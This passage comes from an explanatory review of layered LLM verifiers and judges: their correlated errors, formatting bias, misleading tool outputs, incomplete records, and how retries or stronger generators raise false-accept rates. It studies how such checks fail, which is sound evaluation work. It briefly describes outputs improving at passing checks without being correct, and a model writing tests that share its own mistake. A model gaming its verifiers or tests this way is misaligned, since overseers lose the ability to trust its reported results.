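Li and colleagues argue that this formula is incomplete because it records only whether a judge departed from the most common human label. Suppose 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third. A judge who picks the 10% label is further from human opinion than one who picks the 30% label, but the formula counts both as equally wrong. Li and colleagues therefore compared the full spread of the models' votes with that of the human votes. They found that a panel of 32 models matched human opinion about as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 people drawn at random would. By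 a separate measure, of how varied the judges' departures from human opinion were, the panel was equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people.

The comparison with human opinion is the right measure for learning how people disagree about a sentence, but Kohli's count is more useful for catching errors. No measure comes near 32, and adding judges wouldn't change that. Li and colleagues estimate that the panel is already 94% to 96% as close to human opinion as an unlimited number of similar judges would be.

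All these measures average over every item, so they can miss the value of a verifier that matters only occasionally. One more vote, with a rule for ties, could change the outcome if nine judges split five to four, but not if they are unanimous. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that a count of effective votes can't capture value concentrated in a small set of such questions. An extra check may therefore be useful on close cases even when that count is low.

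### Why pairs of verifiers are not enough

Effective votes have a deeper problem in a series stack. A wrong draft reaches the user only if every layer accepts it, and correlations between pairs of layers do not determine how often that happens. An example is two stacks of three layers, with the wrong drafts divided into four groups of equal size.

| Group of wrong drafts | Layers that accept it in stack A | Layers that accept it in stack B |
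|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and second | All three |
| 2 | First and third | First only |
| 3 | Second and third | Second only |
| 4 | None | Third only |

In both stacks, each layer accepts half the wrong drafts, and any two layers both accept a quarter, as independent layers would. The correlation between every pair is therefore zero, and both stacks count as three effective votes. But stack A lets through no wrong drafts, while stack B lets through a quarter of them.

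Chen proves a general version of this for models that answer questions. A system that picks one of the models' answers, by voting or any other rule, can't be right more often than 100% minus the co-failure rate, which is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. With three or more models, the correlations between pairs aren't enough to determine this rate.

Chen then measured joint failures for 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 MATH-500 problems, all the models failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%, so joint failures were about 2.5 times as common as predicted. On a set of programming tasks, all the models failed on the same 7.9%. For GPQA Diamond, Chen removed the multiple-choice options and asked for free answers, probably because a large group of models will often include one that guesses the right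 option. All the models failed on 12.7% of these questions.

The MATH-500 estimate rests on only 17 problems, and its 95% interval is 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 may also reflect a faulty answer key or a grading mistake rather than 67 mathematical errors. Chen had already regraded all the answers after finding that the original grading program misread some models' replies.

The ceiling is also less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds. Among the 15 models Chen tested first, the best answered 92.3% of the questions in the mixture of tests correctly, and at least one model was right on 96.7%. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 85.0% and 97.0%. Chen tried four programs that predicted from the question alone which model would be right on the mixture, and the best of them achieved only 9% of the possible gain. A verifier has an advantage over those programs because it can read the answers. It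 may also recognise an error it would have made itself, as with the multiplication of 83 by 97, so Chen's ceiling doesn't apply directly to stacks that can reject every answer.

### Another model

If shared errors are the problem, the obvious remedy is to use verifiers that differ from the generator and from one another. Several studies measured how much various differences help. The table lists the correlations they found, starting with runs of a single model. The last column shows the result of adding a second layer in the running example, if the two layers' verdicts on wrong drafts had the correlation listed in that row. The result with one layer is 76.9%.

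| What differs between the two judges | Correlation of their errors | Source | Reliability after a second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Qwen3) | 0.94–0.97 | *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* | About 77.5% |
| Nothing (MiniMax) | 0.66–0.71 | *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* | About 81% |
| The prompt | 0.53 | Scarinci and colleagues | 83.2% |
| The model, but not the company | 0.44 | Kohli | 84.6% |
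| The company | 0.39 | Kohli | 85.3% |
| The company, and sometimes the prompt | 0.34 | Scarinci and colleagues | 86.1% |
| Everything that matters (independent layers) | 0 | Hypothetical | 91.7% |

The last column is a rough guide because the studies used different tasks and their correlations cover all mistakes, not just wrong drafts that a judge accepts. Still, asking the same model again is clearly the weakest option. By the formula for effective votes, an unlimited number of Qwen3 runs in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) would be worth at most about 1.06 votes.

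The table also helps explain an apparent disagreement about model families. Scarinci and colleagues found that changing family matters a good deal. Three judges from different families, all with the same prompt, were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. Kohli found that family hardly matters, with correlations of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. But Scarinci and colleagues' "same family" judges were a single model with different prompts, whereas Kohli's same-family judges were different models from one company, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Together, the results suggest that changing the model helps and that changing the company as well adds only a little.

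Using judges from different companies doesn't guarantee that they make different errors either. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors in Kohli's panel all came from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the most accurate judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

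These correlations are between judges, but a stack also needs a verifier whose errors differ from the generator's. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 21 open models check solutions on nine tests, from Sudoku to factual questions, and measured how much more often accepted solutions were correct than solutions overall. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own work, slightly larger when it checked another model in the same family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. The gain also shrank as the two models' answers became more alike.

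Lu and colleagues found that models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong ones from other families. A developer who upgrades both the generator and the verifier to one company's best model may therefore gain less from the check than before. The largest model in the study had 72 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

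Part of the reason may be that models prefer familiar text. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families choose between pairs of responses. Judges supported responses from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. They also predicted text from their own family more easily, and controlling for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. A verifier that favours its own family's writing is a poor choice to check it, although preferring one response to another is not the same as accepting a false claim.

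Accuracy still matters when choosing a different model. Chen found that a varied group of models beats repeated answers from one model when the two are of similar quality. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and looked for better panels by replacing one or two of them. The best changes replaced judges ranked between first and sixth for accuracy, which mostly duplicated one another, with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels were more varied and 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. Some of that small improvement may be luck, because they used the same items to pick each panel from thousands of candidates and to score it.

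### Other evidence and other methods

Changing a verifier's instructions does not necessarily change its method. When Kohli told the judges to reason step by step before answering, the average correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. A different type of model may also miss the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 items that a decision model called Jev had judged wrongly with high confidence. The combined verdict of three strong language models matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of them. The overlap may be lower on errors Jev made with less confidence, and some of the labels that all these systems contradicted may be wrong.

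Checks that use fixed rules have a better record of catching what models miss. The rules that Zhang, Huang and Qiu wrote for their altered evidence files and the program that checked constructions in *ComBench* both caught errors that a model missed. Neither experiment measured how strongly the two methods' errors correlated.

Outside evidence can do the same for facts, as the parish records would for the village bridge. Looking up every claim takes a lot of work, so *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes finding the cases in which a panel of judges working from memory is likely to accept the same false claim, and checking only those acceptances against outside evidence.

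An external check can share the generator's mistake if the generator helped create the check. Suppose a user asks for a program that rounds prices to the nearest ten cents, and the model misreads this as rounding up. If the same model writes the tests, they will probably require $1.21 to become $1.30, and the faulty program will pass. The program and its tests depend on the same misreading, even though running code is a different method from asking a model for its opinion.

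## Whether the layers check facts or only style, structure and sufficiency

Layers whose errors are independent still won't help if none of them tests whether the output is true. Suppose a research assistant makes 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true. A style check and a structure check each pass 90% of the claims, whether true or false. A sufficiency check tests whether the assistant gathered enough material for each claim. It passes 95% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones, because claims based on too little material are slightly more likely to be wrong. The table compares these layers with a single correctness check that passes 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones, assuming the layers err independently.

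| Layers | True claims left, out of 800 | False claims left, out of 200 | Reliability of accepted claims | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 80.0% | 100% |
| Style | 720 | 180 | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Style and structure | 648 | 162 | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Style, structure and sufficiency | 616 | 146 | 80.9% | 76.1% |
| Correctness only | 760 | 40 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| All four | 585 | 29 | 95.3% | 61.4% |

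The first three layers together raise reliability by less than one percentage point and discard almost a quarter of the claims. The correctness check alone raises it by 15 points and discards a fifth. In log-odds, the sufficiency check adds 0.05 and the correctness check adds 1.56. Matching one correctness check would take 29 independent sufficiency checks, and only 23% of the true claims would pass all of them.

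People agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what real layers test. Sceptics suspect that many verifiers with "accuracy" in their instructions behave much like the style check. Advocates of stacking reply that a capable model will test facts if asked to. The evidence suggests that whether a verifier tests facts depends at least as much on the material it is given as on its instructions.

### Judges that prefer formatted text

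When developers ask a model to judge quality, its judgement is sometimes partly about appearance. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) asked five models to compare pairs of answers with identical content. One answer was in plain prose and the other used markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. The models could pick either answer or call a tie, and a tie was correct.

Soumik scored each judge by taking the share of pairs in which it chose the markdown version and subtracting the share in which it chose the plain one. A judge that chose markdown in 88% of pairs and plain prose in 12% would score 0.76. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.40. Only GPT-4o, at 0.10, was close to neutral.

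Some preference for good formatting might be reasonable, because it makes text easier to read, but the models seem to favor it more than readers do. Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs, and they chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The size of that gap is uncertain with so few people and pairs. Telling the models to reason step by step before choosing reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's to 0.49.

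These figures come from pairs that differed only in formatting, so they don't show that a judge would accept a false claim because it had bullet points. On LLMBar, a test in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive, the same five judges picked the better answer between 66.5% and 83.5% of the time. So they do respond to content, and formatting probably matters most when a draft is borderline.

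### Three court rulings that failed on the law

A Polish experiment is more worrying because the judge's task was explicitly to assess substance. Poland's National Appeal Chamber settles disputes over public contracts, and candidates for it must write a ruling on an invented case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the 2025 exam. The official jury marked the models' rulings, and GPT-4o marked the same texts using criteria from the exam committee and the correct legal analysis.

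| Model that wrote the ruling | Use of the law, out of 30: jury | Use of the law: GPT-4o | Style and language, out of 10: jury | Style and language: GPT-4o | Total, out of 100: jury | Total: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 28 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 85 |

The jury failed all three rulings, but a stack that used GPT-4o as its examiner would have accepted them all at the pass mark of 50. GPT-4o roughly agreed with the jury about the style of the two better-written texts, but its scores on the law differed from the jury's by almost as much as the scale allowed. For that criterion, GPT-4o was instructed to assess whether the ruling relied on laws that exist, are necessary and apply to the case, which is nominally a correctness check.

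The jury found that the models had cited an article that doesn't exist and applied real articles to unrelated points. A program that looked up each citation in the statute would have caught the invented article but not the misapplied ones. Karp and colleagues report that the rulings at first seemed legally sound to the jury, which found the faults only on closer reading.

GPT-4o wasn't a dependable judge of structure either. Bielik's ruling had no complete header and didn't properly identify the parties. The jury gave its construction 1 mark out of 20, and GPT-4o gave it 15. The experiment involved only three texts, one legal case and a judge model that is now old, so it can't establish how often this happens. But it shows that a model can be given the right answer and told to check the law, and still give nearly full marks to rulings that fail on the law.

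### When facts are easier to check than fonts

In a larger study, models tended to judge facts better than form. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested four automated verifiers on the work of AI agents doing 24 investment-banking tasks. Each task came with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that the finished spreadsheets and slides had to meet. Two bankers judged each of the 2,464 criteria, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates among the verifiers for six of the nine types of criterion.

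| What the criterion asks | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Does a stated figure match the brief or the source data? | 4.8% | 11.8% |
| Are the required sections, files and columns there? | 4.9% | 13.6% |
| Is a calculated figure right? | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Does the work follow accounting conventions? | 10.9% | 23.9% |
| Do the fonts, colours and layout meet the specification? | 16.1% | 25.0% |
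| Do figures agree across sheets and files? | 14.1% | 28.8% |

The verifiers made fewer mistakes about stated figures than about fonts. One reason is that many of the criteria include the expected value, for example by requiring a figure within 5% of $102.1 billion. A banker had already worked out the right number, so the verifier only had to find the agent's number and compare the two. But to check that figures agree across several files, the verifier has to trace them itself, and all four had difficulty with this.

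This is encouraging for anyone who can write down the right answers in advance, as a company might for a task it repeats every month. It is less encouraging for users of a research assistant, who ask questions because they don't have the answers. The error rates combine wrong acceptances with wrong rejections, so they can't be converted into likelihood ratios. The two bankers disagreed on 7.9% of the criteria before the senior reviewer stepped in, which makes the lowest error rates look better.

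Dücker and colleagues built one of the four verifiers, Gandalf, which had the lowest error rate on most types of criterion. This may be because Gandalf can use the agent's own tools to check what happened, whereas Archipelago, one of its competitors, reads a text snapshot of the agent's files. The two had similar error rates on the banking criteria, 9.2% for Gandalf and 10.3% for Archipelago. But on a second dataset, of personal-assistant tasks, where a criterion might be whether the agent had sent a message, Gandalf was wrong 5.3% of the time and Archipelago 21.8%. This result fits the idea that a verifier is limited by the evidence it can access, although the two systems also differ in other ways and the second dataset isn't public.

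### Enough material for a wrong answer

A system that answers questions from retrieved documents has to decide when to stop searching. One way is to show a model the question and the passages found so far, and ask whether the passages are enough to answer it. If they aren't, the system searches again or declines to answer.

*Sufficient Context*, by Joren and colleagues, defines sufficiency in terms of the question and the material, not the draft. Given the two notes that place Ali in France, a draft that says France and one that says Italy would get the same verdict, because the check doesn't take the draft into account. The notes may also be wrong, so even a draft that follows them can be false.

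A flawless sufficiency check therefore raises the reliability of accepted answers to

P(the answer is correct | the material is sufficient)

and no further, however many times the system repeats it. Suppose a generator is right 85% of the time when it has enough material and 40% of the time when it doesn't. If its searches find enough for half the questions, it is right 62.5% of the time overall, and a perfect sufficiency check raises that to 85%. If its searches find enough for 95% of the questions, it is already right 82.8% of the time, and the same check adds only about two points.

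A sufficiency check is therefore worth having in a system whose searches often fail. The one in the opening example did little because it rated the material adequate for 94% of the claims.

Developers also use models to check whether a finished answer covers enough, and models seem quite good at this. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length and asked five judges to choose between the full and shortened versions. The judges picked the full answer 88% to 100% of the time. But everything in the shortened version was also in the full one, so the choice isn't evidence of whether either was true. Three of the judges also tended to prefer answers padded with filler that added no facts, so they didn't always distinguish a complete answer from a long one.

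### A search that found 20 documents

Sufficiency and support checks can also go wrong because the model has no information about what it hasn't been shown. The Pilsudski Institute in New York uses an AI research assistant to search a digitised archive of 17,807 documents. When someone asked for documents from 1920, the search tool returned the first 20 and printed "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772 from that year. Neither the assistant nor a model checking its answer could see the other 4,752, or the line of code that set the limit.

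In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) tested how often misleading wording in a tool's output leads models to accept false answers. The test covered cut-off lists, searches that stopped after the first million characters of a document, and estimated page numbers that looked exact. One false answer stated that the archive had exactly 20 documents from 1920. Three models from different companies judged whether each answer was supported by the tool's output, first with the original wording and then with wording that disclosed what was missing. They accepted the false answers in all 90 judgments with the original wording and rejected them in all 90 with the fuller wording.

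Some of the acceptances involved no mistake in reasoning. When a tool's output falsely stated that it had searched the full text of a document, a verifier that accepted the statement was correctly checking the claim against the evidence it had. Concluding from "Found 20" that only 20 exist is more careless. In both cases, a panel of models from three companies did no better than one model, because all three read the same misleading line.

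Jeffries then took 46 false answers that agents had written after reading the original wording. Two models judged each answer, with different questions and different evidence. The table shows how often they accepted the false answers.

| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

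Asking the verifier about correctness made no useful difference when it had only the tool's output, because nothing in that output could reveal the error. Giving it the facts helped only partly when it was asked about support, since a verifier can reasonably take that as a question about the tool's output alone. The false acceptances disappeared only when the verifier had the facts and was asked to use them.

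A verifier that rejected everything would also have scored 0%, because all 46 answers were false. Jeffries didn't measure how many correct answers the models would accept under the same conditions. Someone also had to know which facts were missing in order to supply them. The experiment shows that these models could recognise the errors, but it doesn't give a likelihood ratio for a working stack. Jeffries chose the cases from known faults in a single system and calls the experiment a stress test, so the other percentages aren't estimates of how often this happens.

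It does suggest that a developer's effort would be best spent correcting the tool's message, "Found 20 document(s)", which would help both the agent and every verifier after it. Adding another verifier to read the uncorrected message would achieve very little. Jeffries wrote a prompt that has a coding agent compare what each tool prints with what its code does. This comparison found 12 more faults in the archive system and one in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, whose maintainers accepted the correction.

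Clearer wording didn't fix every error. The archive numbers its documents and page scans separately, and agents often gave a document's number as if it were a scan's. Labelling the numbers reduced these errors only from 100% to 94% of answers, and the verifiers still accepted almost half of the false answers. Jeffries recommends having the software reject numbers of the wrong kind.

### An official record with gaps

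An outside record may supply facts the verifier lacks, but many records are incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested what happens with an incomplete record, using the internet's technical standards, known as RFCs. An RFC never changes after publication, so corrections and improvements come in a new document, and a public index lists which RFCs have replaced which.

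In each faulty item, an answer cited an RFC that had already been replaced, such as RFC 2821 on sending email, which RFC 5321 replaced. Four models acted as judges. They saw the titles, dates and summaries of both RFCs, but any sentence that stated the replacement was removed, so they had to infer that one had replaced the other. In some versions they also saw a line from the index about the cited RFC.

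When the index was correct, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup would have caught all 48, so the models added nothing on this point. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the index, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record reads "in force" | Record reads "no replacement recorded" | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
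|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Gemini could tell from the documents that 23 of the 24 citations were outdated, but when the record listed them as current, it passed all but one of them without comment. RFC 2821 was among those it passed. Even when the record said "no replacement recorded", which was true, the judges did much worse than they had without the record.

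Shah and colleagues can't say why this happened. Trusting an official-looking record is often sensible. In a later trial, they gave the judges the option to report a conflict between the record and the documents. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 citations, which suggests it had often detected the problem before but had no way to report it. The other judges rarely or never used it.

The warning restored most of the lost catches for three judges, but it also brought back their false alarms. Some older RFCs in the test were still in force because newer ones had only amended them. Without the record, Gemini wrongly called 6 of 48 such documents outdated. The record reduced this to zero, and the warning raised it back to 6. The judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting their own reading, rather than weighing the two.

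An incomplete record can still help. Using only the documents, Gemini caught 43 of the 48 outdated citations. With the damaged record, it caught every one that the record listed and almost none of the rest. On these figures, the record would increase the number Gemini catches as long as fewer than about 11% of replacements were missing. For Claude Opus 4.5, which caught 37 of the 48 using only the documents, that threshold is about 37%.

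The same counts suggest that a developer would do better to run the lookup as one layer and have Gemini read the documents as another, without showing it the record. The lookup would catch the 24 citations it listed and Gemini would catch 23 of the others, for 47 out of 48, compared with 25 when Gemini read the damaged record itself. The drawback would be the six false alarms. Shah and colleagues didn't test this as a stack, and the RFCs made the task fairly easy because a replacement usually has almost the same title as the original, whereas a contract and its amendment may look nothing alike.

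### One checker with the sources and one without

Defenders of narrow checks have a good reply to much of this. No single layer has to test everything, as long as its label states what it tests and other layers cover the rest. They can add that a verifier sometimes does its own job better without information that another verifier has, as Gemini did without the record.

Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, describes a writing system built on this principle. A model called the Composer drafts a document from sources. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and rejects it if any claim lacks support. The Critic then scores the draft from 0 to 100 for argument, clarity and completeness, and the system accepts it at 85 or above. The Critic has no access to the sources, because Waites worries that a reader who knows that good evidence exists will overlook a draft's failure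 to present it. The software enforces this restriction, so the Critic can't get round it by ignoring an instruction.

One job shows how the two checks complement each other. The Composer had to summarize a literature review, but its only source was a search transcript with titles, authors and short snippets.

1. The first draft invented themes for the literature, and the Corroborator rejected it.
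2. The second pointed out the problem and asked for clarification. The Corroborator rejected this as well.
3. The third listed the publications without interpreting them. Every claim had support, so it passed the Corroborator, but the Critic gave it 28 because it wasn't the summary the user had asked for.
4. The fourth refused to invent a summary and offered four alternatives. The Critic gave it 85.
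5. The fifth developed the refusal further and scored 92.

Using only the Corroborator, the system would have stopped at the bare list. The Critic alone might have passed the invented themes, since it could not detect that they were invented.

The system's overall results are much less informative. Over 474 jobs, the Corroborator judged 733 documents and marked 381 (52%) as containing unsupported claims. Waites takes this nearly even split as a sign of genuine quality control, but a coin toss would also split them almost evenly. Nobody checked the verdicts against an independent assessment, so the Corroborator's true-accept and false-accept rates are unknown.

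Waites also reports that the Critic's quality score rose by 79% between the first and last drafts. The Composer kept revising until that score was high enough, so a large rise was almost guaranteed. Waites did not compare the system with one whose Critic could read the sources, which would have tested the main idea. All the agents were Claude 4.5 models, and the system wrote most of the paper about itself under Waites's direction. Waites acknowledges these limits and presents the results as a reason to run controlled experiments.

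The paper is more useful for showing what its labels mean. When the Composer tried to describe the system's own features, the Corroborator rejected six attempts in a row. Some of the features existed, but the documents it had to check against didn't describe them. Rejecting those descriptions was right because the Corroborator checks whether sources support a claim, though it would have been a mistake if the check were for correctness. Conversely, if a source contains the line "Found 20 document(s)", a draft that wrongly says the archive holds 20 documents could pass both the Corroborator and the Critic.

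A developer who used this design for the research assistant could truthfully tell users that each answer agrees with its sources and addresses the question. Calling the answer "verified" would claim more than either layer tested. To claim that an answer is true, the developer would need another layer that checks the sources, for instance by comparing the tool's count with the archive's index.

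## What happens when outputs get better at passing the checks

A false-accept rate describes a verifier paired with a particular generator, so it can change when the generator changes, even if the verifier stays the same. Suppose the developer of the research assistant finds that a layer accepts 30% of wrong drafts. The developer might then install a better model to write the drafts, have the assistant redraft rejected answers until one passes, or train it on the verifier's verdicts. In each case, more answers will probably pass. Sceptics expect many of the extra answers to be errors that the checks can't catch, while advocates of stacking expect most of them to be correct and add that the verifiers can improve too.

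### A stronger generator with the same verifier

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. The verifiers judged each solution without seeing the right answer. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model, so its false-accept rate rose from 32% to 83%. Even if it accepted every correct solution, its likelihood ratio would have fallen from 3.1 to 1.2.

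Zhou and colleagues largely ruled out the explanation that strong models fail only on hard problems, where any solution is difficult to check. They used only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, and compared one wrong solution from each generator. In the examples they studied, weak generators contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. Two verifiers that reason at length before giving a verdict also had more trouble with the stronger generators' errors.

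A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, so accepted answers can still become more reliable. Suppose the generator is right 50% of the time and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 32% of the wrong ones. Then 75.8% of accepted answers are correct. If an upgrade makes the generator right 90% of the time but raises the false-accept rate to 83%, 91.6% of accepted answers are correct. But the check now improves accuracy by less than two percentage points, down from almost 26 before the upgrade.

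*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) found a similar pattern in a cascade, a system designed to save money. A cheap model, called the student, answers every question, and a verifier decides which answers an expensive model should replace. With GPT-4o mini as the verifier on school mathematics problems, the false-accept rate rose from 12% for a student with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion. The three largest students had about the same rate, given the margins of error.

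This comparison is weaker than Zhou and colleagues' because each student failed on a different set of problems. The marking may also have exaggerated the rise. An exact-match program marked roughly 70 or more of 300 answers wrong even for the larger students, which is a lot for school mathematics. If some of those answers were correct but in an unexpected format, accepting them was not a verifier error.

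The same thing happens with software tests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined programs that 17 models wrote for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's. Fluent reasoning can't mislead a test suite, so the most likely explanation is that a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs. External checks therefore also need to be measured again after a model upgrade.

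Some verifiers, such as reward models, are easier to adjust because they give each output a score and the developer chooses the pass mark. Iyengar compared Llama-3.1-70B with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B using 19 reward models. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, because its answers scored higher overall, whether right or wrong. When Iyengar reset the pass mark so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only nine accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would produce.

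### A stronger verifier as well

The developer could also upgrade the verifier. On hard mathematics problems, Rajput and colleagues kept a 7-billion-parameter student model and replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 as the verifier, which cut the false-accept rate from 42% to about 5%. They don't consider the upgrade worthwhile, because GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong, and the expensive model had to replace every rejected answer.

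For reliability, though, this is an excellent result. The figures imply that GPT-4.1 rejected about 74 of the 78 wrong answers and 18 of the 122 correct ones, so it was about 17 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. About 96% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 61% of the student's answers overall. A perfect verifier would still have sent 39% of the questions to the expensive model, and GPT-4.1's mistakes raised that share by only seven percentage points.

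A good verifier is easiest to find when the generator is weak. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers, and GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the generators got stronger. When Qwen2.5-72B was the generator, neither verifier improved accuracy by more than about 10 points, even on the problems where verification helped most. A developer who uses the best available model as the generator has no stronger model to check its outputs.

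### Trying again until something passes

Retries raise yield, and it is easy to mistake this for a rise in reliability. Iyengar derives a formula that separates the two. If every attempt has the same chance of being correct, and the system stops at the first accepted draft or after *N* attempts, then

share of questions answered correctly = reliability × (1 − (1 − yield)ᴺ).

Here reliability and yield are the figures for a single attempt, so more attempts change only the second factor.

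The table applies this to a verifier that accepts every correct draft and 30% of wrong ones. In the last three rows, the generator is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the other half.

| How often the generator is right | Attempts allowed | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | No answer | Reliability of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 80.0% | 6.0% | 14.0% | 93.0% |
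| 80% | 10 | 93.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 1 | 10.0% | 27.0% | 63.0% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 10 | 26.8% | 72.3% | 1.0% | 27.0% |
| 80% or 10% | 1 | 45.0% | 16.5% | 38.5% | 73.2% |
| 80% or 10% | 3 | 56.5% | 30.8% | 12.6% | 64.7% |
| 80% or 10% | 10 | 59.9% | 39.6% | 0.5% | 60.2% |

With the weak generator, ten attempts produce 17 more correct answers per 100 questions and 45 more wrong ones. A second independent layer with the same error rates would raise reliability from 27% to 55%, which no number of retries can do.

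On the mixed questions, retries lower reliability. The system answers most of the easy questions on the first attempt, so later acceptances come mainly from the hard ones, where the generator is usually wrong. This resembles the survivorship effect among wrong drafts, except that here the hard questions remain.

### Five attempts or fewer

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, gave the first full treatment of retries with imperfect verifiers. They had models write many programs for each task in HumanEval and a similar set called MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and a larger set of hidden tests to check whether the accepted programs were correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers passed the original tests because they contained only whole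 numbers.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. For some weaker models, the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so even unlimited retries could not make these models as accurate as GPT-4o with a single attempt.

This is consistent with Iyengar's finding that tests accept a larger share of a strong model's wrong programs, because Iyengar's figure is a share of wrong programs and Stroebl and colleagues' is a share of accepted ones. Suppose Vicuna-7B is right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85% of the time. With Iyengar's false-accept rates and tests that pass every correct program, about 88% of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs would be correct, compared with 95% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's share is higher because it writes far fewer wrong programs.

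Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts a system should make if computing is free but wrong answers are penalized. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one lost a fixed number of points, and giving no answer scored zero. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they studied. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero attempts.

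The reason is simple. If *r* is the chance that an accepted program is correct and *c* is the penalty, submitting it gains points on average only if

*r* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

With a penalty of four, *r* must exceed 80%. Programs for easy tasks may clear that threshold, but after several failed attempts the remaining tasks are mostly hard ones, where an accepted program is less likely to be correct.

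The tasks were simple and the models are now old, so the limit of five isn't a general rule. A subset of tasks with poor tests caused much of the difference between models. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose only slowly with more attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain why. The ceiling isn't specific to programming, because the formula holds for any verifier that accepts some wrong answers.

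### More judges, or the highest score

Later experiments tested whether a better way of choosing among the drafts could raise the ceiling. Iyengar used recorded verdicts from eight language-model judges to compare the verdict of one randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine verdicts drawn the same way. On GPQA's science questions, the majority vote raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points with four drafts to choose from and by 4.8 points with 64. On MATH-500, it made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong answers had passed at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote would usually accept them too.

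Other systems return the highest-scoring draft instead of the first one to pass. Generating more drafts can then change reliability, because the winning score tends to be higher, and answers with higher scores may be either more or less likely to be right. Iyengar tried this with scores from Weaver, the ensemble that weights verifiers by how often they agree. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was right 86% of the time with four drafts and 93% with 64. On GPQA, it was right about 43% of the time, less often than answers accepted by a single judge.

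When choosing the highest-scoring answer does help, most of the benefit comes from the early drafts. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) studied 185 collections of scored answers. In the median collection, ten drafts brought accuracy within about three points of its best value.

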